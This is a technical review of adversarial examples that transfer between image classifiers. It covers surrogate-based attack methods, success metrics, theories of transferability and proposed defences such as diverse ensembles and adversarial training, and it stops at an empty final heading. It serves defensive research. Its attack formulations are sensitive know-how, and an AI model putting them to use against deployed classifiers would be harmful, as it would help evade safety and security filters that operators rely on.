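# Defending AI systems against adversarial examples that transfer between models: proposed research directions and their results

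## Transfer attacks, the proposed defences and how to measure progress

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. In the usual example, small changes to a photograph of a stop sign make an image classifier report a speed-limit sign, though a person still sees a stop sign. Many adversarial examples also cause errors in models they weren't designed for, a property called transferability. In a transfer attack, the attacker prepares the adversarial example on a model they can work with directly, the surrogate model, and then uses it on one they can't, the victim model.

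Keeping a model's weights secret is weak protection because adversarial examples made on other models can still fool it. Researchers have proposed stronger defences: ensembles of deliberately different models, training on attacks from many models, large-scale adversarial training, cleaning the input before classification, and classifiers whose answers come with a proof that input changes below a given size will not alter them. Most of the work concerns images, where an attacker can follow a gradient to adjust pixel values smoothly, which is harder to do with words.

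### How an attack moves from surrogate to victim

The attacker works within a perturbation budget, ε, which is the largest change the test allows. A norm measures the size of the change. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the budget caps the change to any single pixel value, and under the ℓ2 norm, it caps the Euclidean length of the whole change. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a review and benchmark of more than a hundred transfer attacks, uses ℓ∞ with ε = 16/255, so each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, may change by at most 16. The budget is a crude proxy for whether a person would notice the change. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) points out that some attacks are not bounded by any norm, and that researchers have not agreed on how to evaluate them.

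Let *x* be the original image, *y* its correct label, *f* the classifier and *L* its loss, a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. The attack is then a constrained maximisation:

$$x^{adv} = \underset{x' :\ \|x'-x\|_p \le \varepsilon}{\arg\max}\ L(f(x'), y)$$

The attacker searches all images within the budget for the one on which the classifier does worst, and any wrong label will do. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks the wrong label in advance and pushes the classifier towards it. Targeted attacks transfer much less readily.

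Nobody can search all those images, so attackers use the gradient, which gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest when the pixels change. The fast gradient sign method, from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, takes a single step and moves every pixel value by the full budget, up or down according to the sign of the gradient:

$$x^{adv} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(f(x), y))$$

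Later versions take many small steps and clip the image back inside the budget after each one. Wang, Ge and colleagues use ten steps of 1.6/255 each.

All this requires the gradient of *f*, which a transfer attacker does not have. The attacker instead takes a surrogate *f′* that performs the same task, either a public network or one trained for the purpose, solves the maximisation on *f′*, and submits the resulting image to *f*. An image that fools the surrogate may not fool *f*. In the benchmark of Wang, Ge and colleagues, the plain ten-step attack prepared on ResNet-50 fools ResNet-50 on 99.6% of images but fools VGG-16, another convolutional network, on only 36.5%. The perturbation has overfitted to the surrogate, much as a model can overfit to its training data.

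Most research on transfer attacks tries to reduce that overfitting. Some attackers add momentum to the steps to keep their direction stable, or randomly resize and pad the image before computing each gradient. Others target the surrogate's intermediate features instead of its final output, change how gradients flow back through it, or attack several surrogates together. Some train a generator network that then produces a perturbation in one pass. A defence that stops the plain ten-step attack may fail against any of these.

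The usual measure is the attack success rate. For a set *A* of adversarial examples, with *f* now the victim model:

$$ASR(A) = \frac{1}{|A|} \sum_{x_i^{adv} \in A} \mathbb{1}\big(f(x_i^{adv}) \neq y_i\big)$$

The indicator function is 1 when the victim's answer is wrong and 0 when it is right, so the formula gives the share of adversarial examples that the victim gets wrong. Gu and colleagues define a related measure, the fooling rate, which is the same share calculated only over the examples that fooled the surrogate. If 800 of 1,000 examples fool the surrogate, and the victim gets 400 of those 800 wrong and all the other examples right, the attack success rate is 40% and the fooling rate is 50%. Neither formula subtracts the mistakes that the victim would have made on unaltered images, so a victim with poor clean accuracy (accuracy on unaltered inputs) looks more vulnerable to the attack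 than it is, unless the testers first remove the images it already gets wrong.

### What each attacker can see

Transfer is one of three ways to attack a trained model. The three differ in how much of the model the attacker can observe. Query-based attacks, another of the three, come in two forms.

| Attacker | What the attacker sees of the victim | How the attacker proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | Architecture, weights, loss and gradients | Solves the maximisation on the victim itself |
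| Query-based, with scores | The confidence scores for each submitted input | Estimates the gradient from the way the scores move |
| Query-based, with labels only | The final label for each submitted input | Searches along the border where the label changes |
| Transfer | Nothing before the attack | Solves the maximisation on a surrogate and submits the result |

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the fullest official account of these threats. The March 2025 edition treats white-box attacks mainly as a worst-case test, because a real attacker is unlikely to know the model so completely. It reports that recent query-based attacks typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries. That is few enough to worry an operator, but an operator who limits or monitors queries has a chance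 to notice the attack. A pure transfer attack gives no such warning, because the first input the target model receives may already be the finished adversarial example.

In practice the categories overlap. Vassilev and colleagues allow for "gray-box" attackers, who may know the architecture but not the weights, or have data drawn from the same distribution as the training set. Many transfer attackers have such knowledge without inside help. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2023) observe in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Machine Learning-Powered Networks* that the best classifiers tend to use well-known architectures and a standard loss, and that an attacker can also train a surrogate on the victim model's responses to queries. Researchers evaded the security company Proofpoint's email filter in a related way, by training a shadow model and using what they learned from it against the real system.

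It is less clear how often criminals use transfer attacks. Vassilev and colleagues describe a case study in which Apruzzese and colleagues examined about 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. They found 100 adversarial examples, whose creators had cropped, masked or blurred images without computing a gradient. Results on gradient-based transfer attacks therefore cover only some of the attacks that a deployed system will face.

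### Early history

Adversarial inputs are older than deep learning. In 2004 Dalvi and colleagues, and separately Lowd and Meek, showed that spammers could defeat the linear classifiers in spam filters. Modern research on the subject began with *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which introduced the term "adversarial example". The researchers looked for the smallest change to an image, measured by ℓ2 length, that would make a classifier give a label they had chosen. For every network and every sample they studied, they found an altered image that was hard to tell from the original.

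They also found that the examples transferred. A relatively large fraction fooled networks with a different number of layers or different starting weights, and a relatively large fraction fooled networks trained on a disjoint set of images, so a defender gains little by keeping the training data private. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples were not simply the result of overfitting to one model or one training set. They suggested feeding the examples back into training, and in one experiment they kept a pool of them and refreshed it as the network learned. Later adversarial training grew out of this idea.

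Goodfellow and colleagues introduced a one-step method that produced adversarial examples fast enough to use throughout training. They used it to lower a network's test error on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They also offered the first explanation of transfer, that networks behave too much like linear functions. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reported experiments that contradict that explanation's central assumption, and the causes of transfer remain in dispute.

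Two further results widened the threat. Papernot and colleagues (2016), whose work Gu and colleagues summarise, showed that adversarial examples transfer between different kinds of classifier. Examples made on support vector machines or decision trees can fool neural networks, and the reverse. Their evidence comes from small datasets because these older methods do not scale to large ones. Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, prepared their attacks on several surrogates at once, a method that Wang, Ge and colleagues still use as the baseline for attacks of this type. Defenders could then no longer assume that an attacker would rely on a single surrogate, whose quirks might not match the victim's.

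### What the surveys propose

The two surveys devoted to transfer offer little to a defender. Gu and colleagues list many open problems, nearly all about making attacks stronger or measuring them better. Transfer weakens when the victim has a different architecture, targeted attacks transfer badly, and transfer between large models that handle both images and text is still limited. Gu and colleagues also ask how to train surrogates that yield more transferable examples, and whether attacks that combine optimisation with a generator network would do better. They reasonably argue that better attacks make for better tests of defences, but this leaves open what a defender should build.

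Wang, Ge and colleagues concentrate on comparing attacks fairly. They found that newer attacks sometimes failed to beat established baselines when all were tested with the same settings. They recommend comparing attacks within one category, using the current published weights for standard networks, and reporting how much computation each attack needs. They also want testers to save adversarial examples as ordinary image files before using them, because an attack that works only with unrounded numbers would fail in practice. Their benchmark uses five defences to test the attacks: an adversarially trained model, randomised smoothing, and three methods that clean the image. They devote one sentence to future work, and in it they describe stronger defences as a harder target for attackers.

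Broader surveys devote more space to defences. Wang, Sun and colleagues sort defences into those that detect an attack and those that make the model itself more robust. They name four recurring difficulties: the computation needed for training, loss of clean accuracy, getting a method to work in other settings, and gradient masking. A defence masks gradients when it makes them useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. Masking is especially misleading for transfer attacks, because they don't need the victim model's gradients.

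Vassilev and colleagues are more selective, and judge that three classes of defence have proved resilient: adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification, which uses logical or geometric methods to prove facts about a network's outputs. However, adversarial training and smoothing lower accuracy, and verification does not yet scale to large networks. They are sceptical of detection, citing a result by Tramèr that detecting adversarial examples is as hard as classifying them correctly.

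The NIST list covers attacks on trained models in general, not just transfer attacks. A white-box attacker can do everything a transfer attacker can, so a model that truly withstands every change within the perturbation budget also withstands transferred ones. But a defence might stop most transfer attacks and still fail against someone who has the model's weights. Such a defence would not belong on NIST's list, though it might still be useful to an operator who keeps the weights secret. Researchers proposed ensembles of diverse models specifically to counter transfer, but these ensembles are not in any of the list's three classes. The case for them, and for training on attacks from other models, rests on the papers that proposed them.

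### The directions of defence

*Diverse ensembles* combine the outputs of several classifiers, trained to have different weaknesses, into one answer. A perturbation that fools one classifier should not fool the others, which makes it harder for an attacker's surrogate model to match the whole ensemble.

In *training on attacks from many models*, the defender trains one network on correctly labelled adversarial examples generated using a pool of other networks. The defender cannot know which surrogate model an attacker will use, but hopes that resistance to attacks from a varied pool will extend to attacks from models outside it.

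*Large-scale adversarial training* trains a network on adversarial examples made against it at every step, and uses more data, a larger network or longer training. A model that resists input changes found with its own gradients should also resist those found with another model's.

*Purification* cleans each input before passing it to the unmodified classifier, often using a diffusion model, a generator trained to turn noise into realistic images. The cleaning relies on what ordinary images look like, so it should remove a perturbation regardless of which surrogate the attacker used.

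*Certified robustness* methods prove that no perturbation within a stated radius can change the system's answer, including one crafted on another model. They either change how the system reaches its answer or check the network directly. Randomised smoothing takes the first approach, with the classifier taking a majority vote over many noisy copies of the input.

The term "model-agnostic objective" often comes up in connection with these proposals, but it is used loosely. It could describe purification, which works in front of any classifier, or smoothing, which can wrap any classifier. It is more useful in a narrower sense, as a training goal that is not tied to the gradients of one network, such as resisting attacks drawn from a pool of other models. Training on attacks from many models has such an objective, but ordinary adversarial training does not, because its attacks follow the gradients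 of the network being trained.

### Five tests of progress

Robust accuracy is a model's accuracy on inputs altered by a stated attack within a stated budget. A high score can come from a good defence or from a weak test. Vassilev and colleagues note that Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, and that Tramèr and colleagues later broke thirteen published defences. Five tests help to identify real progress.

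A defence should be tested against surrogates and attacks not used in training, because a network trained on attacks from ResNets may have learned to resist only those. The test should include surrogates from another family, such as vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, and attacks of another type, such as those from a generator network. Gu and colleagues report that the choice of victim models can change the ranking of attacks. The choice of surrogates could presumably change the ranking of defences too, so a result from one pair of models is weak evidence.

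One measure of a defence is whether it survives adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of that defence. Vassilev and colleagues want researchers to try to break the defences they propose, though they concede that this is slow and that people often do it badly. It is debatable how much a white-box failure should count against a defence built only to stop transfer, since a transfer attacker does not have the weights. But an attacker who has read the paper can train a model with the same method and use it as the surrogate. A defence that fails this test depends on keeping its training method secret as well as its weights, but the method is no longer secret once it is published.

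One measure of a defence is how much accuracy it loses on clean inputs. Most inputs to a deployed system are benign, and a small fall in accuracy on all of them can do more harm than rare attacks would. Vassilev and colleagues recommend plotting defences by several properties at once. The plot reveals any defence that is both less robust and less accurate than another, but it can't determine which is better when one is more robust and the other more accurate.

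Some defences need extra computation during training, and others need it each time the system is used. Adversarial training with a ten-step attack needs roughly eleven gradient computations per batch, compared with one in ordinary training, but the finished model runs at normal speed. Purification, smoothing and ensembles need extra computation for every answer, because the system must clean the input, process many noisy copies of it or run several networks. A method that needs little computation to train may therefore be too slow for a busy service, so a fair comparison has to report the computation needed for both training and use.

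NIST's taxonomy describes results in this field as routinely incomparable because papers differ in their assumptions and methods. Even details that look trivial can make results incomparable. Wang, Ge and colleagues note that newer weights for the standard ResNet networks are already more robust than the old ones, so two laboratories that both report on "ResNet-50" may have tested different models. A result is more credible when a group with no stake in the defence has reproduced it on a public benchmark, with a fixed budget and attacks the defence's designers did not choose.

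## Theory: why adversarial examples transfer and what could stop them

Two linear classifiers can show why some attacks transfer and others don't. Each has 100 weights, all either +1 or −1, and labels an input by the sign of its score. Both score a certain input at +5. The attacker can inspect only one classifier, the surrogate, and may change each of the input's 100 values by up to 0.1. They move every value by 0.1 in the direction that lowers the surrogate's score. That score falls by 10, to −5, so the surrogate's label flips.

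The effect on the victim depends on how many of its 100 weights have the same sign as the surrogate's. If 80 match, those changes lower the victim's score by 8 and the other 20 raise it by 2, so the score falls from 5 to −1 and the victim gives the wrong label. If only 60 match, the score falls by 2, to 3, and the label is still correct. But if the attacker triples the budget to 0.3 per value, with the same 60 matches, the score again falls by 6 and the victim gives the wrong label.

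With *n* weights of size 1 and a budget of ε per value, the victim's score falls by

$$\varepsilon\, n \cos\theta$$

where θ is the angle between the two sets of weights, treated as vectors. The cosine is 0.6 when 80 weights match and 0.2 when 60 match. A linear classifier's weights are also the gradient of its score, so this cosine measures gradient alignment. Poor alignment makes the attack more expensive without preventing it. Someone who knows the victim's weights needs a budget of just over 0.05 to flip its label. A transfer attacker needs just over 0.083 when 80 weights match and 0.25 when 60 match. The attack is useless at every budget only if the cosine is zero or negative.

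Deep networks are harder to analyse because their gradients change with the input. Researchers have tried to explain why separately trained networks have similar weaknesses, and to determine how far a defender can reduce the similarity.

### Overlapping adversarial subspaces

An attacker usually has more than one direction to choose from. In the example, the attack had an ℓ2 length of 1 and lowered the surrogate's score by 10, though a fall of 5 would have reached the decision boundary, the border where the label changes. Directions half as effective as the best one would therefore do. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, calculated how many mutually perpendicular directions achieve at least a share α of the best direction's effect. In an input space of *d* dimensions, the maximum is

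$$k = \min\left(\left\lfloor \frac{1}{\alpha^2} \right\rfloor, d\right)$$

because the squares of the shares cannot add up to more than 1. With α = 0.5, four perpendicular changes each bring the surrogate's score to zero. At three times the budget, α falls to 1/6 and there are 36 of them.

Tramèr and colleagues used this result to find such directions in networks trained on the MNIST digits. With perturbations of ℓ2 length up to 5, they found an average of 44.28 perpendicular directions that fooled a small fully connected network (the surrogate), and 24.87 of these also fooled a deeper one (the victim). Random perturbations from the space these directions span fooled the surrogate 99% of the time and the victim 89% of the time. The overlap was smaller for two convolutional networks, where only 2.24 of 15.18 directions transferred. Random perturbations from the spanned space still fooled the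 victim 63% of the time. The more dimensions each model's adversarial subspace has, the more likely two such subspaces are to intersect.

They also measured the distance between the models' decision boundaries by starting from test inputs and moving towards an input of another class, towards an adversarial example, or in a random direction. For most pairs drawn from a logistic regression, a support vector machine and a neural network, the two boundaries were closer to each other than the input was to either. An attack that goes slightly past the surrogate's boundary will therefore usually also cross the victim's.

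Adversarial training hardly changed this. It increased the average gap between the surrogate's and victim's boundaries in the adversarial direction from 0.32 to 0.63. Since the surrogate's boundary was 1.64 from the input, a perturbation of about 2.3 could cross both, well within the budget of 5. This was an early form of adversarial training on a small dataset, so the result is weak evidence about later versions that use stronger attacks.

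### Non-robust features

The geometry leaves open why separately trained models put their boundaries in similar places. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, trace the similarity to the data. They define a feature as any function *f* that turns an input into a number. For labels *y* of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if it still does so after the worst permitted change δ:

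$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0 \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta} \, y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

A non-robust feature is useful but not robustly useful.

Suppose an input consists of two independent measurements, both normally distributed. The first averages +1 or −1, depending on the label, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages +0.1 or −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The sign of the first measurement gives the right label about 84% of the time, and the sign of the second about 98%. The best classifier relies heavily on the second measurement and reaches almost 99% accuracy. But an attacker who can change each value by 0.2 can reverse what the second measurement indicates. Any other classifier trained on data from the same source will learn nearly the same weights, so the attack transfers. A classifier that ignores the second measurement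 is much harder to fool, but its accuracy on unaltered inputs is only 84%.

To test whether real images contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They chose a wrong class for each training image, altered the image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class, and recorded the wrong class as its label. The whole training set looked mislabelled to a person. They then trained a new network on this set and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled images.

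| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet test images |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, wrong class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, wrong class fixed for each true class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the strictest test. If every dog is labeled "cat" in training, a network that learns what dogs look like will wrongly call dogs cats in the test. The network still scored 43.7%, compared with about 10% for guessing, so it must have learned something useful from the perturbations. In a separate experiment, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that mainly kept the features an adversarially trained network relied on. Ordinary training on that set produced a fairly robust classifier.

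The evidence about transfer is less direct. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network architectures on a relabelled dataset made with a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from it were also the ones that the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled most often. One would expect this if transfer came from shared non-robust features, but it is a correlation across five architectures. Nakkiran, by contrast, constructed adversarial perturbations that did not transfer, and networks could not learn a good classifier from them. His result also means that non-robust features cannot explain every adversarial example, which Ilyas and colleagues accept. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether these patterns count as useful features at all.

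### Gradient size, gradient alignment and the choice of surrogate

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, looked for properties of the two models that would predict whether an attack transfers. They treated the loss as roughly linear within the budget. Under that approximation, an attack of ℓ2 length ε along the surrogate's gradient raises the victim's loss by about

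$$\varepsilon\, \|\nabla_x \ell_{victim}\|_2 \cos\theta$$

where θ is now the angle between the two loss gradients. The length of the victim's gradient measures its own vulnerability, and it limits what any attacker can do, including one who has the weights. The cosine measures how much of that vulnerability the surrogate exposes. In the opening example, halving all the victim's weights while keeping its score at +5 would halve the damage. The attack that matched 80 weights would lower the score by only 3, and the victim would give the right answer even though the alignment had not changed.

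They also identified the surrogate's complexity as a factor. A very flexible model can have an irregular loss, and an attack that maximizes it may stop at a local maximum that no other model shares, not even the same type of model trained on different data. Simpler models have steadier losses and usually make better surrogates. A defender can't do much about this, because the attacker picks the surrogate.

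Demontis and colleagues tested these ideas on handwritten digits, Android malware and faces, using linear classifiers, support vector machines, random forests and neural networks. Target models with larger gradients were easier to attack, and surrogates whose gradients aligned more closely with the target's produced more successful attacks. The range of model types is a strength, though the datasets are small by current standards.

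The feature and gradient accounts are compatible. If two networks learn the same non-robust features, as Ilyas and colleagues describe, their losses will tend to rise in the same directions. This gradient alignment can be measured, and a defender can try to reduce it during training.

### Upper and lower bounds on transfer

*TRS* (Yang et al., 2021) proves bounds on the probability that an attack transfers between a surrogate model *F* and a victim model *G*, and also proposes a method for training ensembles. The versions below are for targeted attacks with an ℓ2 budget of ε. An attack counts as a transfer only if both models label the original input correctly and both give the altered input the attacker's chosen label. Both bounds assume that the models are β-smooth, meaning that moving an input by a distance *r* changes either model's loss gradient by at most β*r*, so the gradient changes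 slowly when β is small.

The upper bound is

$$\Pr(\text{transfer}) \le \frac{\xi_F + \xi_G}{\ell_{min} - \varepsilon B\left(1 + \sqrt{\frac{1+\overline{S}}{2}}\right) - \beta\varepsilon^2}$$

Here ξ is a model's average loss on clean inputs, and ℓ_min is the smallest loss that either model has for the attacker's label on a clean input. *B* is the maximum length of either gradient, and S̄ is the highest cosine similarity between the two gradients anywhere in the input space. The bound holds only when the budget is small enough to keep the denominator positive. The square root is the cosine of half the angle between the gradients. It appears because any single attack direction is at least that half-angle away from one of them.

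An invented example shows how much each term matters. The average losses add up to 0.2, with ℓ_min = 3, ε*B* = 0.5 and βε² = 0.1. If the gradients are identical somewhere, so that S̄ = 1, the probability of transfer is at most 10.5%. If they are perpendicular everywhere, the limit falls only to 9.8%. If they are still perpendicular everywhere but the models are less smooth, with βε² = 2, the formula gives 1.37, which rules nothing out because a probability can't exceed 1.

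The lower bound is

$$\Pr(\text{transfer}) \ge (1-\alpha) - (\eta_F+\eta_G) - \frac{\varepsilon(1+\alpha) + c_F(1-\alpha)}{c_G+\varepsilon} - \frac{\varepsilon(1-\alpha)}{c_G+\varepsilon}\sqrt{2-2\underline{S}}$$

In this formula, α is the largest share of attacks that fail on the surrogate, η is a model's error rate on clean inputs, and S̲ is the lowest cosine similarity between the two models' gradients. The constants *c* depend on each model's losses, gradient lengths and smoothness. Only the last term compares the models' gradients, and it shrinks to zero as the gradients become identical.

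The lower bound can be uninformative even when transfer is certain, as it is when *F* and *G* are the same network and every attack succeeds on it. In that case *c_F* can't be smaller than *c_G*, so the third term subtracts at least 1 whenever its denominator is positive, and the formula guarantees nothing. The bound is still useful because it shows that greater similarity raises the guaranteed minimum and that a smaller β brings the lower and upper bounds closer together.

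Two models can have perpendicular gradients and still be fooled by the same adversarial examples. Suppose their decision boundaries zigzag along the same narrow strip, one sloping up wherever the other slopes down. The gradients are perpendicular almost everywhere, but any step across the strip crosses both boundaries. If each zigzag is much smaller than the perturbation budget, the gradient at the original input is a poor predictor of where the attack will end up. In smooth models, the gradient keeps roughly the same direction across the whole budget, so models with different gradients are fooled by different perturbations.

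Yang and colleagues tested this by training two ensembles, one only to make its members' gradients dissimilar and the other to make its members smooth as well. Under a 50-step white-box attack on MNIST with ε = 0.1, robust accuracy was 0.0% for the first and 93.0% for the second. This result fits the theory, although the attack used each ensemble's own weights and so didn't test transfer from an outside model. The bounds also depend on the most extreme gradient similarity anywhere in the input space, so a developer who measures gradients on test images can't rule out a higher value elsewhere.

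Later work on smoothness is in some tension with this advice. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, 2025) reports that adversarial examples transfer more readily between models with a lower Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast a model's output can change. This constant is different from β, but Yang and colleagues encourage smoothness by penalising large gradients, which also tends to make outputs change more slowly. The two findings can both be true, because smoothing makes each model harder to attack but can also make an attack on one more likely to work on the others if their gradients remain similar. To counter this, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny pushes corresponding layers of the ensemble's members towards perpendicular transformations, so he too combines smoothness with diversity.

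### Limits on any defence

If two models are each 95% accurate on ordinary inputs, both must be right on at least 90% of them. This agreement doesn't guarantee that adversarial examples will transfer, because accuracy on ordinary inputs doesn't determine how a model treats adversarial ones.

Tramèr and colleagues examined the hypothesis that adversarial examples always transfer between two models if both are accurate and neither is robust. They found that something close to this holds for the task of telling handwritten 3s from 7s. Without using any model, they moved each image a distance of 4 towards the average image of the other class. Accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39% for a linear model, from 99.3% to 51% for a quadratic model, from 99.3% to 43% for a fully connected network, and from 99.9% to 76% for a convolutional network. They proved that such a shift can fool a model if the model's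 final weights point roughly along the difference between the class averages and its internal features preserve the direction of the shift. Any accurate quadratic classifier for this task met both conditions.

They then refuted the general hypothesis by altering the images so that the two central pixels had the same sign in every 7 and opposite signs in every 3. A linear model can't use this pattern, but a quadratic model can, because the product of the two pixels is positive for a 7 and negative for a 3. Both models were accurate and easy to fool, but the perturbation that fooled one didn't fool the other. On the original images, more than 60% of attacks had transferred. A defense can therefore stop transfer without making a model robust to white-box attacks, at least on a dataset built for the purpose. However, an attacker who suspected that the victim might be either model could combine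 the two perturbations.

Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024) proved a broader result in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*. Every classification task covered by their definitions allows at least one of three things: a watermark, an adversarial defence or a transferable attack. A watermark here is a hidden behaviour that the model's owner can trigger with special inputs and that a recipient of the model can neither remove nor detect. A defence is an accurate classifier that either answers a batch of inputs mostly correctly or flags the batch as an attack. A transferable attack is a batch of inputs that causes every defender with the stated resources to make many errors, and that no such defender can tell from ordinary data.

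The proof sets up a game between one player who plants watermarks and another who tries to remove them. A method that reliably defeats watermarks can be turned into a defence. If no such method exists, the proof yields either a watermark or a transferable attack.

The theorem's assumptions limit what it implies about image classifiers. Each input must have one correct label out of two, and the task must be learnable to a low error. The attacker and defender are circuits of limited size. For a task that a circuit of size *S* can learn, the theorem's defence has a size proportional to *S* but only withstands attackers smaller than roughly √*S*. Głuch and colleagues derive a rule of thumb from this: a defender facing an attacker who can use an amount of computation *T* should use about *T*². The attacker may inspect the defender's classifier, and the defender may refuse to answer. Attack inputs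 need not be small changes to ordinary ones, so the theorem doesn't conflict with a proof of robustness inside a fixed radius. It also doesn't identify which of the three possibilities applies to a given task, and more than one can apply.

Głuch and colleagues use cryptography in their example of a transferable attack. Inputs are points on a circle, and a hidden line through the centre divides them into two classes. Half the data arrives encrypted, under a scheme that lets anyone compute on the points without decrypting them. The attacker learns the line to within an error of about ε, picks a point near it, and encrypts that point. The defender can't tell that the point is unusually close to the line, because all encrypted points look alike. Even a defender with more computing power than the attacker gets too many of these points wrong. The main theorem doesn't quite cover this example, because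 one encrypted input can have many valid answers. Głuch and colleagues also prove that any task with a transferable attack must contain a form of cryptographic hardness. They show that a defence exists against every attacker, even one with unlimited computing power, when the true labelling rule comes from a sufficiently simple family (one of bounded VC dimension). These results don't establish whether a defence exists for natural photographs, but no general theorem rules one out.

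### Superposition

In recent theory, one possible cause of adversarial examples is superposition. This is the storage of more features than a network has dimensions, which forces the features to overlap. For instance, three features in a two-dimensional space can be at most 120 degrees apart. At that spacing, a change of 1 along one feature changes the readings of the other two by −0.5. An attacker might exploit this interference by making many small changes whose side effects add up.

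Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that superposition may be a major cause of adversarial examples, or even the main one. In toy models, they found that changing the amount of superposition changed robustness, and that changing robustness through adversarial training changed superposition. In ResNet18, a real image classifier, they showed only the second effect, so adversarial training might reduce superposition as a side effect, without superposition having caused the model's vulnerability. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) develops a similar explanation using toy models and public datasets.

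Superposition can explain transfer only if networks trained on similar data also arrange their features in similar ways. Two networks could both represent more features than they have dimensions but arrange them differently, and the same perturbation would then cause different interference in each.

### Attacks on inputs and attacks on representations

How similar two networks are on the inside turns out to matter a great deal for one kind of attack and not at all for another. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, compare attacks that change the input with attacks that change a network's internal representation of it. They start with two networks that compute exactly the same function but use different internal coordinates. The surrogate turns an input into a representation φ(*x*) and scores it with weights *w*. The victim uses *Q*⁻¹φ(*x*) and the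 weights *Q*ᵀ*w*, where *Q* is any invertible matrix. The two matrices cancel:

$$(Q^{T}w)\cdot\big(Q^{-1}\phi(x+\delta)\big) = w\cdot\phi(x+\delta)$$

A change δ to the input therefore changes both models' scores by the same amount. If the attacker instead adds δ directly to the representation, the surrogate's score changes by *w* · δ and the victim's by *w* · *Q*δ. These are equal only when *Q* preserves the component of δ along *w*.

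If *Q* is a random rotation or reflection in *H* dimensions, the attack is as likely to help the victim as to harm it, and its typical effect is about √(2/(π*H*)) of its effect on the surrogate, or 3.5% for 512 dimensions. This is an idealised case, since real networks are neither identical in function nor random rotations of each other.

To test the idea on real networks, Gupta and colleagues trained ten ResNet18 classifiers on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random seeds. Perturbations to the images often transferred between networks. Perturbations to internal layers fooled the networks they were optimised on but mostly failed on others, even when they were optimised against as many as seven networks at once. Attacks on the first layer sometimes transferred, perhaps because the networks had not yet diverged much at that depth. The pattern also held in language models, where artificial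 prompt vectors that bypassed the vocabulary rarely worked on a second model. The researchers use this distinction between attacks on inputs and attacks on internal representations to explain why image attacks transfer poorly between vision-language models unless the models' representations are closely aligned.

This is a problem for any defence that only changes a network's internals. Two networks can have completely different representations and still make the same mistakes on the same inputs. An ensemble needs members with different decision boundaries, and comparing their hidden layers does not test for that.

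### Predictions for the proposed defences

Most of the entries below are inferences from the theories, but some have direct support in the papers. Ilyas and colleagues describe adversarial training as a way to stop networks using non-robust features, and Demontis and colleagues recommend shrinking the victim model's gradients.

| Defence | Overlapping subspaces | Non-robust features | Gradient size and alignment |
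|---|---|---|---|
| Diverse ensembles | Succeed if few directions fool several members at once | Succeed if members rely on different non-robust features | Succeed if gradients differ across the whole budget and the members are smooth |
| Training on attacks from many models | Succeeds if attacks from different surrogates share a few directions | Succeeds if the pool covers the non-robust features that attackers will use | Reduces alignment with surrogates like those in the pool; may leave gradients large |
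| Large-scale adversarial training | Succeeds if it moves the boundary beyond the budget in every direction | Succeeds, at some cost in clean accuracy | Succeeds by shrinking the victim's gradients, whatever the surrogate |
| Purification | Succeeds if cleaning removes changes along the shared directions | Succeeds if it removes non-robust features, including informative ones | Succeeds if the cleaner and classifier together respond weakly to small changes |
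| Certified robustness | Succeeds within the proven radius, however many directions there are | Succeeds by preventing reliance on features that a change within the radius can reverse | Succeeds by limiting how far the answer can move within the radius |

The theories differ most over training on attacks from many models, which works only if attacks from unfamiliar surrogates resemble the ones in training. *PubDef* (2023), which proposes such a defence, tested this directly by taking 264 adversarial examples made on various surrogates for each of three CIFAR-10 images and measuring how many directions accounted for most of the variation. It found some evidence that attacks made on robustly trained surrogates share a small subspace. This is encouraging, but those are only some of the attacks an attacker might use. Tramèr and colleagues found about 25 transferable directions per digit between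 just two small networks, which suggests that the space to cover may be large.

If the feature account is right and a dataset has only a few highly predictive non-robust features, the accurate members of an ensemble will tend to learn the same ones, and forcing them to learn different features will reduce accuracy. This problem did not arise with the altered 3s and 7s because Tramèr and colleagues had added a second, perfectly predictive pattern. They left open whether any real dataset contains such an alternative.

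If superposition is the main cause, adversarial training should work better in larger networks, which have more room to keep features apart. Ensembles should also be more robust when their members pack features differently. Purification would not reduce the interference inside the classifier, so it would have to remove the perturbation before the input reached the classifier.

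## Controlled experiments: ensembles of deliberately different models

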